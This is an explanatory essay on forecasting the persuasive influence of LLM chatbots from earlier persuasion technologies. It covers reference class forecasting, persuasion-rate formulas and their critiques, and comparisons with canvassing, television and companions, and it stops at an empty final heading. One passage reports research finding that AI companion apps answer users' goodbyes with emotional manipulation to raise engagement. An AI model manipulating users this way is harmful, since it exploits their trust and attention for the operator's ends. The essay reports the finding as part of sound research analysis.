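# Choosing reference classes from earlier persuasion technologies to forecast AI influence

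## Why forecasters disagree about what to compare AI with

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. With further training they can answer questions and hold a conversation, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chatbots can argue for a position as easily as they can explain one, so researchers, governments and campaigners want to know how much chatbots will change what people believe and do. Many forecasts start from earlier means of persuasion, such as pamphlets, broadcasting, election advertising, canvassing and conversation between friends. The forecasts differ widely, and much of the difference comes from which earlier case the forecaster picked.

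Forecasters can disagree about how much the same chatbot will sway people because they compare it with different earlier influences. Suppose a chatbot that favours a carbon tax talks with voters during the year before a referendum. A forecaster who compares it with campaign advertising will expect support for the tax to hardly move, since field experiments in American general elections put the average effect of advertising and campaign contact on vote choice near zero. One who compares it with partisan television will expect a somewhat larger shift. Economists who studied towns with and without Fox News estimated that the channel added about half a percentage point to the Republican vote, and the effect on viewers must have been larger because many residents never watched it. A forecaster who compares the chatbot with a trusted friend or a spouse may expect a large shift, though good measurements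 of their influence are scarce.

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to predict it. The base rate is how often, or how strongly, an outcome occurred in that class. For persuasion, the most trustworthy base rates come from randomized experiments. For example, a researcher recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns half of them to talk with a chatbot about a proposed tax. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait, so if their answers later differ by more than luck would explain, the conversation caused the difference. If 54 percent of those who talked with the chatbot support the tax, against 50 percent of the rest, the treatment effect is four percentage points. This is an average, so the researcher cannot tell from it which people changed their minds.

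### Forecasting from past cases

The case for starting with base rates goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), whose *Intuitive Prediction* separated singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases came out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable. Forecasting from a class of similar cases later became known as the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case as the inside view.

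*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own example of a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. He could think of nothing that made this team better. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

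Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the singular information away. Their procedure moves the intuitive estimate toward the class average, and moves it further the less predictable the outcome is. In symbols,

forecast = m + r(s − m),

where m is the average of the reference class, s is the forecaster's own estimate from the details, and r runs from 0 (impressions of this kind predict nothing) to 1 (they predict perfectly). Take a forecaster who has studied chatbots closely, expects a shift of 10 points, and sets r at 0.2. If the class average is zero, the forecast is 2 points. If the class average is 8, the forecast is 8.4. These numbers are invented, but whenever r is low the choice of class does most of the work, and two people who agree about everything a chatbot can do may still end up far apart.

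Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a planning method called reference class forecasting. The planner chooses a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, then works out the distribution of their outcomes and where the new project falls in it. Flyvbjerg reports that cost forecasts for rail projects were off by 44.7 percent on average and had not improved over 70 years of data. The method's first practical use came in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. *Survival of the Unfittest* (Flyvbjerg 2009) reports that it raised the planners' estimate from £320 million to £400 million, which left a 20 percent risk of overrun.

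Much of this success may not carry over to AI persuasion. Flyvbjerg had several hundred earlier forecasts to work with, and he knew which way planners tend to err. He also conceded that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good class is harder to find for "new and unfamiliar technologies". LLMs are a clear example of such a technology. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people use the good reputation of reference class forecasting to support much looser reasoning. He would reserve the word "analogy" for comparisons with few cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, the experiments on election campaigns form a real reference class, while a comparison between AI and the printing press is an analogy.

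### One case, many classes

Flyvbjerg's routine begins with choosing a reference class, and philosophers have long known that no mechanical rule settles that choice. John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. An insurer estimating a man's chance of living to 80 can use the survival rate among men, smokers, marathon runners or people with his family history. Each rate will be different, and the data do not determine which one to use. If the insurer combines all these traits, the class may contain only that man.

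Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That helps when one class contains another, but it helps less with a chatbot, which belongs to both "political messages" and "conversations with somebody the listener trusts", because neither of these contains the other. A forecaster also cannot avoid the problem by treating probability as a personal degree of belief, as subjectivists do. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the subjectivist, classical, logical and propensity accounts each have their own variant of it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, showed that statistical tools can reduce the difficulty for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once. Those tools cannot solve it for a single case such as the arrival of persuasive AI.

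Forecasters must still weigh how much data a reference class offers against how closely it resembles the case being forecast. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this trade-off with the sales of a new book. Sales of all hardcover novels give a well-measured distribution, but the novels have little in common. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them and the new one may fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might serve best. The trade-off is harsher for AI. There are many experiments on campaign messages, but a leaflet cannot answer an objection. A year of daily conversation with someone likeable looks much more like what some chatbots offer, but there are hardly any experiments on its effects.

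### Barnes's forecast from several classes

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes works through several comparisons, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, and shows how each one affected her estimate.

She began with brief political persuasion. Canvassing and similar efforts in the United States seemed to have small effects, if any. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. In a review of propaganda and misinformation, she found measurable effects of around one or two percentage points of vote share. She reasoned that if a short exposure could convert people, we would see more people change their minds after a particular film or article.

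An evolutionary argument supports the same conclusion. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate, so natural selection should have left few simple tricks that let an untrusted party change someone's behaviour in important matters. Deliberate attempts to find such tricks, including the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success, though she doubted that the programme was well run. The argument applies only to short dealings with parties people have no reason to trust, and people have good reasons to listen to somebody who has often been right or kind.

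Barnes raised her estimate because of that gap. The past effects were small, but so were the doses, often a few minutes of television a week. Human persuaders have always lacked the time for much personal conversation, a limit that AI removes. So she suggested that the better comparison might be "an opinionated and charismatic spouse". Such a companion can persuade a user over many conversations if the user trusts it and comes back before the effect wears off.

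The spouse comparison is the most interesting part of Barnes's post but also the least supported. It raises her forecast more than any other reference class, yet it has no established base rate. Barnes admitted that data on friends and partners are hard to get, and she listed the influence of a new partner among her open questions. Couples tend to agree, but this is weak evidence that partners influence each other, since people choose partners who already think as they do.

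She then defined three benchmarks. For each, the system would have to work with a probability of about one half on a given person.

| Benchmark | What happens to the user | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | Knows beforehand that the AI may lie and fake its sources, talks with it for as long as they like, and then trusts it above other sources for at least the next few days | 15% |
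| Companion bot | Forms an emotional bond over some months; the bot sways their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic partner would, in a direction its controller chooses | 30% |
| Assistant bot | Prefers its advice to that of friends on questions they cannot check, and lets it filter their news | 30% |

Each percentage is Barnes's estimate of the probability that the benchmark would be technologically possible at least a year before AI became capable of long-horizon strategic planning, given roughly $100 million of effort on top of general progress in machine learning. It is not the share of people who would be persuaded, or the chance that somebody would build such a system. She counted AI as capable of strategic planning if it could make general plans over months, well enough for instance to do 90 percent of a chief executive's job. Someone who was sure that companion bots would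 work, but expected strategic planners to arrive in the same year, should therefore have answered close to zero. Barnes called the figures "very made-up numbers".

AI now gets the interaction time that Barnes thought decisive, at least from people who sought out a companion, so part of the companion benchmark has been met. According to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), the companion apps Chai and Replika have millions of active users, and Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their AI companions. In later work, he and his co-authors found that many such apps respond to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, which sometimes raised engagement after the farewell up to 14-fold. These findings don't show whether the companions shift anyone's politics.

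### What might set AI apart from earlier persuaders

A forecaster can also pick a reference class and multiply its effect. A reader who commented on Barnes's post found even her moderate benchmarks too exotic and proposed taking whatever effect media had in 2020 and doubling it for content made with newer AI tools. The reader gave no evidence for the factor of two, but the proposal makes it clear that forecasters can disagree about the base rate or the multiplier.

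Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, looked further back and at whole societies. He compared persuasion and people's defences against it with weapons and armour, whose balance has shifted several times over the centuries. Arguably persuasion gained ground with the printing press, again with radio and again with the internet, and he noted suggestions that printing helped to cause Europe's religious wars and that radio assisted totalitarian movements. He listed six coming tools, including chatbots, recommendation feeds and a "coach" that advises a human persuader during a conversation. He argued that AI tools could also learn from millions of conversations with similar people, whereas older propagandists had slow and noisy feedback. Yet he expected gradual progress, better defences and only a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. He gave 5 percent credence to the idea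 that the problem might matter more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Three inventions are a small sample and wars have many causes, so his precedents are better evidence that small individual effects could add up than of how large those effects will be.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) lists the differences more systematically. An AI system can draft many replies and choose the one most likely to persuade. It never tires, costs little per conversation, can check in with a user as often as is most effective, and can play a role, such as a therapist, that gives its words authority. But it has no body or first-hand experience, many people distrust new technology, and nobody knew whether people's tendency to conform to those around them extends to a private chat with a machine. The paper gives the direction of each factor's effect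 but not its size. Low cost, for example, lets a persuader reach more people without making any single conversation more convincing.

*Lies, damned lies, and language statistics*, a review published in April 2026, concluded that models were roughly as persuasive as untrained human participants. Two months later, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than experts as well. According to Techdirt, those experts included professional canvassers and championship debaters. Techdirt also quotes a caution that the studies asked people to talk for 14 minutes on average, while people outside a study can decline to engage. Barnes had taken the best human persuaders as a lower bound on what is possible, and AI now exceeds that bound in short conversations. But canvassers have only a small effect in actual campaigns, so a system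 that is more persuasive than they are may still have a small effect there.

This is why well-informed people can accept such results and still expect AI to have little influence. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist whose team tested political messages written by AI, said in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that the small shifts they found would not by themselves "destabilize society". *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, covers flattery, sales techniques, political advertising and cults, and finds mostly small effects or poor research. It concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now. Yet it recommends more research on long-term influence from AI companions, which its human comparisons cover least well.

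Kahneman and Tversky suggested predicting a different quantity when a new product's predecessors seem too unlike one another to compare. For example, the percentage by which a project exceeds its budget can be compared directly across two industries, even if their development costs have nothing in common. For persuasion, the equivalent is how many percentage points a given amount of exposure moves a given opinion, which researchers can measure for a leaflet, a television channel or a chatbot.

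## Defining the forecast and putting past effects in one unit

"AI influence" is too vague for anyone to look up its base rate. In the earlier example of a chatbot that favours a carbon tax in the year before a referendum, a forecaster has to decide whose views count (all adults, registered voters or only the chatbot's users), which topic the forecast covers, which outcome to measure and on what date. The forecaster must also specify who is doing the persuading and what voters would have read and heard without the chatbot.

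Stated opinions are the easiest outcome to measure, but they can be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with AI models for seven minutes on average. The models urged some participants to sign one of eight real petitions and chatted with a control group about something non-political. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. It also raised stated support for the petitions, but the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the model to concentrate on information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on stated support but left its effect on signing about the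 same. One experiment compared only 15 versions and the other only eight, so they could have missed a modest link between opinions and signing. Still, forecasters cannot assume that a ranking based on opinions will hold for donations or votes.

The right base rate also depends on the population. In the same experiments, the effect on opinions came mostly from people who did not yet support the petition, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who already did. A campaign trying to win over opponents would therefore need a different base rate from one trying to get its supporters to act, even if both used the same chatbot.

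Voting may be even further from stated opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), the political scientist John Zaller cites research by Gabriel Lenz showing that people who adopt their party leader's position on an issue "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Some studies measure something weaker than opinion change. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies whose outcomes include attitude change, intentions, compliance and "perceived message effectiveness", or how persuasive people judge a message to be. Those judgments rarely track a message's actual effect, so they are no use as a base rate.

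When the effect is measured and what AI is compared with can matter just as much. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, its users moved 0.363 points towards supporting immigrants on a five-point scale. Five weeks later the difference was 0.206 points. Another group, who watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, moved 0.349 points. The chatbot had a clear effect compared with no persuasion, but the effect was not detectably different from that of the teacher's video, so a campaign that would otherwise have shown that video would change almost nothing by replacing it with a chatbot.

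In that experiment, the chatbot told some participants it was a human and others it was an AI, which made no difference to the result. That finding helps in forecasting the effect of a short chat with a stranger, but it is weak evidence about a companion someone has trusted for months. The forecaster therefore has to specify the relationship as well as the speaker.

A forecast for the carbon tax could estimate how many percentage points higher the yes vote among registered voters would be on referendum day if a widely used chatbot favoured the tax than if it stayed neutral. Both cases assume the same campaign otherwise.

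### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller treated opinion change as two steps, an idea he took from William McGuire's 1968 work. A person first receives a message, meaning they come across it and understand it, and then accepts or rejects it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. In Zaller's theory, they are also better at noticing when a message clashes with their values, so they reject more of the messages that do. They may therefore be harder to persuade than voters who follow politics less closely.

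Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested Zaller's model on the 1988 Canadian election, which centered on a free trade agreement with the United States. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65 percent knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. That fits Zaller's account of reception. The results fit his account of acceptance less well, because among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no more likely to form an opinion in line with their values. This was a single election, and Zaller still thought in 2012 that the core of his model worked well. The Canadian result doesn't undermine the model's separation of reception from acceptance, which is the part useful for forecasting.

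A reference class can be informative about one step, reception or acceptance, and nearly useless for the other. When researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot, they learn how often people accept its message once they have received it, but very little about how many voters would discuss tax policy with a chatbot if nobody paid them. Audience figures for cable news show how many people a channel reaches, but not whether it changes any minds. Chen and colleagues criticise almost all earlier research on political persuasion by LLMs for leaving out reception. A forecaster can take estimates of reception and acceptance from different classes, but has to keep track of which step each estimate covers.

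### The persuasion rate

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced a measure in 2007 that takes both steps into account, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of consumers, voters and donors. The persuasion rate estimates the percentage of people who changed their behaviour, among those who received a message and were not already persuaded:

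f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, in percent.
- T is the treatment group, which the persuader tries to reach, and C is the control group.
- yT and yC are the shares of the two groups that do what the message asks.
- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups that receive the message.
- y0 is the share that would have done it without any message. Where nobody has measured y0, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use yC instead.

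All the shares are fractions, so 80 percent is 0.8. To derive the formula, we can write f as a fraction too and assume that a share y0 of each group would act without the message. Of the remaining 1 − y0, a share e receives the message, and a share f of those people change their behaviour. The total share who act is y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's total from the treatment group's removes y0 and leaves the difference in e, multiplied by f × (1 − y0). Dividing by the difference in e and by 1 − y0 gives f. This works if exposure is random and f is the same for everybody.

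DellaVigna and Gentzkow illustrate the formula with an imaginary mailing that urges people to vote and raises turnout by one percentage point. Only 10 percent of the treatment group received the mailing, and 80 percent of people were going to vote anyway. That leaves 2 percent of the group (0.1 × 0.2) who received it and needed persuading. Half of them voted because of it, so the persuasion rate is 50 percent, even though the rise in turnout looks small.

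Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers door to door in New Haven before the 1998 congressional election. Turnout was 47.2 percent in the treatment group and 44.8 percent in the control group, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. The canvassers reached only 27.9 percent of the people on their list. Dividing 0.024 by 0.279 gives 0.086, and dividing that by 0.552, the share who would not have voted without canvassing, gives a persuasion rate of 15.6 percent.

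Gerber and Green also mailed cards with the same content, and turnout rose from 42.2 to 42.8 percent. The persuasion rate of 1.0 percent is a lower bound, because nobody knew how many people had read the cards and DellaVigna and Gentzkow counted every recipient as exposed. If only a quarter read them, the rate would be about 4 percent. Several other rates in their survey are lower bounds for the same reason, and a forecaster who treats them as plain estimates will underrate mail compared with canvassing.

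A forecaster can also run the formula in reverse to estimate the change in support from a persuasion rate. If the chatbot will talk about the carbon tax with 20 percent of voters, 60 percent of voters do not yet support the tax, and the persuasion rate is 10 percent, support should rise by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 1.2 percentage points. These invented figures show how a fairly high persuasion rate can produce only a small change in support.

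### Why Fox News's small effect gives a large rate

Election results need a different version, because a party's vote share counts only the people who voted. A television channel can raise that share by winning over the other side's voters or by bringing non-voters to the polls. If v is the party's share of the votes cast and t is turnout, then approximately

f = 100 × (vT − vC) / (eT − eC) × tT / (1 − vC).

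In DellaVigna and Kaplan's study of Fox News, the Republican vote share was 56.4 percent in towns with the channel on cable and 56.0 percent in the others, a gap of 0.4 points. The channel's arrival added only 3.7 percent of residents to its audience. The last factor in the formula is 1.024, so the rounded figures give 0.004 / 0.037 × 1.024, about 11.1 percent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report 11.6 percent. Using the 56 percent vote share in the ordinary formula by mistake would give about 25 percent.

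This adjustment can shrink large differences between results. The independent Russian channel NTV raised the vote share of the parties it favoured by 2.2 points. In a small survey, free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* raised the Democratic share by 11.2 points, 28 times the effect of Fox News. But the persuasion rates are 10.2 percent for NTV and 20.0 percent for the *Post*, and the largest of the three outlets' rates is about twice the smallest. Most of the difference in raw effects came from how many people each outlet reached.

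Any error in the exposure figure causes an error in the persuasion rate. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that blames opponents, calculates the rate at which such rhetoric on Twitter persuaded people to donate. For the same effect on donations, the rate is 0.94 percent on the broadest assumption about how many people the rhetoric reached, and 9.45 percent if it reached a tenth as many.

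### Jun and Lee's criticism

A deeper problem with the formula is that the term 1 − y0 describes the whole population, while the people who receive a message because of a campaign may be quite unlike everybody else. Jun and Lee (2022) showed in *Identifying the effect of persuasion* that the usual measure therefore does not in general equal the true persuasion rate of any group, and often overstates the true rate.

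In an extreme case, the usual formula can give a persuasion rate above 100 percent. Suppose that 50 of 100 voters already support the carbon tax and never open the chatbot. The other 50 do not support it, and all of them use the chatbot once it is available. It persuades 45 of them, so the true rate is 90 percent. Support rises by 45 percentage points, exposure rises by 50 points, and half the population did not support the tax beforehand, so the formula gives 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 180 percent. The error arises from counting half of the chatbot's users as initial supporters, when none of them were.

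Impossible rates also occur in real data. When Jun and Lee re-examined an experiment that gave Chinese students access to the uncensored internet, they found a median "persuasion rate" of 101 percent across 11 outcomes. For the *Washington Post* experiment, they found a rate of 110 percent when they defined exposure as reading a newspaper at least several times a week. The free subscriptions had raised the share of such readers by only about six points, so the formula divided by a very small number. When Jun and Lee counted everybody who accepted the subscription as exposed, the rate was 14 percent. The two calculations use somewhat different samples, but most of the gap comes from the definition of exposure.

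Jun and Lee propose defining the persuasion rate more strictly, as the share of people who would act if they received the message, among those who would not act without it. In symbols, it is P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0), where Y(1) is 1 if a person acts after receiving the message and Y(0) is 1 if the same person acts without it. Researchers can never observe both outcomes for one person, so they can usually estimate only a range for the rate.

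To calculate the range, Jun and Lee assume that the message never drives anyone away from the action it recommends. The low end is then (yT − yC) / (1 − yC), which does not include exposure. For the New Haven canvass, it is 0.024 / 0.552, or 4.3 percent. This would be the true rate if a visit would have had no effect on anyone the canvassers failed to reach. The high end is 100 percent, because nobody knows how those people would have responded to a visit.

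They also define a local persuasion rate for "compliers", the people who receive the message only because the campaign or channel made it available. In New Haven, these are the residents whom canvassers reached. The visits raised their turnout by 8.6 points, so their persuasion rate was 8.6 percent if none of them would have voted otherwise, and higher if some would have. The familiar 15.6 percent is correct if, without a visit, they would have been as likely to vote as everybody else.

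For Fox News, the rate over the whole population could be anywhere from 0.5 to 99.7 percent, a range too wide to be of much use. Among people who would watch the channel only if their local cable system carried it, the rate is at least 11.7 percent, or at least 37.5 percent when the comparison is between towns in the same county. The original figure was therefore not necessarily too high for the channel's viewers, but it would be a mistake to apply it to people who would never have watched.

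Jun and Lee recommend that researchers always report the low end, and add the upper end and the local rate where the data allow. The best data record exposure and behaviour for the same individuals. With such data from the *Washington Post* experiment, the population rate lies between 7 and 63 percent and the local rate is about 81 percent, but the sample is so small that the 80 percent confidence interval for the local rate runs from 12 to 100 percent. For AI, the local rate suits a forecast about people who will take up a chatbot once it becomes free. A forecast about a country where everybody uses one needs the population rate, which past studies estimate much less precisely.

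A plain treatment effect can also mislead in the other direction. In *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, Jun and Lee (2024) point out that the effect must be small when few people are left to persuade, however well the message works. Suppose 90 percent of a channel's viewers would have voted for its party anyway, and the channel wins over another 5 percent. The treatment effect is 5 points, but the channel persuaded half of the viewers it could have persuaded. Jun and Lee also define a reverse rate, the share of the party's voters in the audience who would have voted differently without the channel. Here it is 5 out of 95, or about 5 percent. All these numbers describe the same event, so a forecaster who compares a 5 from one study with a 50 from another will wrongly conclude that the studies disagree.

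### Converting between scales, shares and rates

Many experiments on AI report the average change in participants' agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than votes or persuasion rates. An average shift of 4 points could mean that everyone moved 4 points and nobody changed sides, or that 8 percent of people jumped from 25 to 75 and the rest didn't move. In a referendum, the first shift would change no votes, while the second would add 8 percentage points to the yes vote.

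To convert a scale shift into a change in the share who agree, a forecaster needs to know how opinions were spread beforehand. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, and everyone above 50 counts as agreeing. If the average starts at 50, a shift of 4 points for everyone raises the share who agree from 50 to about 55.3 percent. If the average starts at 20, the same shift raises the share from about 15.9 to 19.3 percent. If everyone was exposed, the persuasion rate is about 11 percent in the first case and 4 percent in the second.

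Chen and colleagues report both kinds of figure for their immigration experiment. The chatbot's effect was 0.363 points on an index that averages three questions with five answer options each, or about 9 percent of the scale's range. On the tuition question alone, the share who agreed rose by about 13 percentage points. A reader who compared the 9 with a 13 from another study would conclude that one chatbot was more persuasive, even though the two figures measure different things. Calculating a persuasion rate would also require the share of the comparison group who agreed.

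Even "percentage points" can mean different things. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI competed with professional canvassers to persuade people to give away part of a £1 bonus, and beat them by 14.7 percentage points. People who talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked with the canvassers. In a table of persuasion rates, the same figure would mean that the share of people who donated was 14.7 percentage points higher. It is safest to convert results only where the original data or a full breakdown of the answers is available, and otherwise to compare studies that used the same measure.

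### Forced exposure and ordinary life

In a paid survey experiment, almost everyone in the treatment group receives the message, so eT − eC is close to 1 and most of the uncertainty that Jun and Lee describe disappears. The resulting rate measures how people of this kind respond when they take in the message, including those who, outside the experiment, would have closed the window, changed the channel or never opened the door.

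A field rate covers a different group of people than a forced rate does. The New Haven figure comes from people who were at home and answered the door, and the Fox News figure from people who chose to watch once they could. If people mostly choose messages they already agree with, few of them may be left to persuade. If they choose out of curiosity, they may be easier to persuade than the average survey participant. The forced rate could therefore be higher or lower than the field rate even with the same message and quality of attention. In practice attention differs too, since Hackenburg and colleagues caution that paying participants secures a degree of attention that a chatbot may not get elsewhere.

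The persuasion rate also does not adjust for how much exposure each person had. The Fox News data counted as a viewer anyone who watched at least one full half-hour block in a week, and the channel had been available for up to four years. A canvasser's visit was a single doorstep conversation, and it aimed to get people to vote at all, which is probably easier than changing whom they vote for. The similar rates of 11.6 percent for Fox News and 15.6 percent for canvassing may therefore reflect months of viewing in one case and a few minutes of talk in the other. DellaVigna and Gentzkow kept laboratory evidence and self-reported attitudes out of their main comparison, so most chatbot experiments would not have qualified for it. A forecaster who compares chatbot experiments with the studies that did qualify should record for each rate who chose to be exposed, for how long, and what they then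 did.

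## Judging whether a past case is a fair comparison

Careful studies of persuasion often seem to contradict one another. One study concluded that politicians can shape public opinion just by announcing their positions, and another that people stick with their first opinion whatever reasons they hear. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman 2022) examines three such pairs. The studies in each pair differed in at least two of four respects: who spoke to whom, what the message was, which outcome the researchers measured, and the setting. The study of politicians, for example, used statements from legislators and measured opinions again at least a week later, while the other used arguments without a source and measured opinions almost at once.

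A forecaster who borrows a base rate needs to know about such differences. Eight questions cover the ones most likely to change the size of an effect:

- How long does each exposure last, and how often does it recur?
- Did the audience choose it?
- Can the audience reply and get an answer?
- Does the audience trust the source, and what does it think the source stands to gain?
- How many opposing messages does the audience meet?
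- How familiar is the topic, and have the parties taken sides on it?
- What does the requested action cost in time, money or risk?
- How long after the exposure do researchers measure the outcome?

### Why these features matter

Longer and more frequent exposure lets a persuader make more arguments, repeat the good ones and earn trust. The gains must eventually shrink, because someone who is already persuaded cannot be won over again. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, it is still unclear whether repeated conversations with a chatbot sustain or add to its effect.

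People tend to pay more attention to messages they have chosen, though many who choose a message already agree with it. Unwanted messages can backfire. Druckman contrasts two experiments on social media. In one, researchers paid Republicans to follow a Twitter account that sent them 24 messages a day from liberal sources, and the Republicans became more conservative. In the other, researchers nudged Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side. The users were free to ignore these outlets, and their political opinions did not change. Druckman suspects that the flood of hostile messages caused the backlash, but the experiments also differed in platform and source.

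A persuader who hears an objection can answer it, and conversation may also make people less defensive. In an experiment by Druckman and two colleagues, Democrats who watched a Fox News segment in favour of oil drilling became more opposed to drilling. Democrats who watched it and also discussed drilling in a group that included Republicans became less opposed.

Listeners have reason to discount a source that knows little or has something to gain. Studies in Druckman's review suggest that activists who openly push for change often put people off, and that people learn less from ordinary acquaintances than from knowledgeable and trustworthy ones. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) suggests that being an AI does not so far count against a source. But such a label doesn't show who instructed the AI, or why.

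Opposing messages can cancel each other's effects or make people think harder about which side is right. Chong and Druckman studied arguments about whether to allow a hate group's rally. The public safety argument swayed people when its source was credible and the source of the competing free speech argument was not.

Opinions on a familiar topic have less room to change. In another study, politically engaged people had already heard the economic case for a publicly funded casino and strongly favoured it. Hearing the case again made no difference, and they rejected arguments about gambling addiction. When parties have taken sides, many voters follow their own party, but how closely they do so depends on the issue. Ben Tappin studied 34 policy questions and found that party cues had an impact of 15 percent on opinions about whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve, but only 1 percent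 on opinions about whether police should wear body cameras.

People who agree with a message may still not act on it if acting takes time or money. In experiments by Adam Levine and Reuben Kline, warnings that climate change threatened health and food supplies raised support for clean energy policies. Similar warnings made people less likely to join a climate group, perhaps because reading about losses reminded them how little time and money they could spare.

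The last question matters because effects usually fade. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a little over half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, so an answer collected just after a conversation would poorly predict a vote the following month.

### Earlier persuaders and three uses of LLMs

The table gives rough answers for a typical case of each kind. These answers are judgments, and particular cases will differ. For instance, a newspaper in a dictatorship may face no printed opposition.

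| Case | Exposure | Chosen? | Two-way? | Trust and apparent interest | Opposing messages | Topic and party cues | Action sought | Delay before measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print propaganda | Minutes, sometimes repeated | Partly | No | Varies; motive often plain | Many, unless censored | Often familiar | Support, votes | Months or years |
| Broadcasting | Hours, over months | Mostly | No | High among regular viewers | Few on the same channel | Familiar; strong cues | Votes | Months or years |
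| Political ads | Seconds, many times | No | No | Low; motive plain | Many | Familiar; strong cues | Votes | Days or weeks |
| Recommendation feeds | Minutes or hours a day | The app, but not each post | Barely | Depends on who posted | Mixed | Anything | Clicks, shares | Weeks or months |
| Microtargeting | Seconds, several times | No | No | Low; motive plain | Fewer, if rivals miss the message | Picked to suit the group | Votes, donations | Minutes to weeks |
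| Canvassing | Minutes, usually once | No | Yes | A stranger; motive plain | Many | Familiar; strong cues | Turnout, votes | Days or weeks |
| Friends | Hours, over years | Yes | Yes | High; little to gain | Few, if friends agree | Anything | Anything | Rarely measured |
| Advisers | Minutes or hours, when needed | Yes | Yes | High; may earn a fee | Few, without a second opinion | Unfamiliar; weak cues | Often costly | At the decision |
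| **LLM as campaign bot** | Minutes, once or twice | Rarely | Yes | Low, if the sponsor is known | Many | Familiar; strong cues | Signatures, votes | Minutes, in most experiments |
| **LLM as assistant asked for advice** | Minutes, often repeated | Yes | Yes | Fairly high; no obvious stake | Few in the chat | Often unfamiliar; weak cues | Trivial to costly | At the decision |
| **LLM as daily companion** | Hours a week, for months | Yes | Yes | High; owner's motive hidden | Few in the chat | Anything | Anything | Rarely measured |

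Canvassing is the best match for a campaign bot because both involve a short conversation that the voter did not ask for, with a persuader who plainly wants something. The main doubt is whether voters will give the bot as much attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that long conversations packed with information shifted attitudes most, but it is unclear whether people will put up with them outside a survey. If most voters close the window after one line, advertising is a closer comparison.

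A general assistant is closer to an adviser, such as an accountant, than to a canvasser. A voter who asks one how a carbon tax would affect heating bills wants an answer, may not have a firm opinion, and sees no reason for the assistant to prefer one side. Asking an assistant is also unlike most political talk between friends, since Druckman cites research showing that people mostly end up discussing politics with those who resemble them and do not seek out whoever knows most.

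For an AI companion, the nearest comparisons are close friends and partners. Canvassing is also two-way, but a five-minute visit is a poor guide to the effect of talking for half an hour a day, which adds up to more than 180 hours over a year. The comparison with friends is also imperfect, because a company can change an AI companion's opinions overnight.

The same model can fill all three roles, so "What is AI persuasion like?" has no single answer.

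### Broad classes and narrow ones

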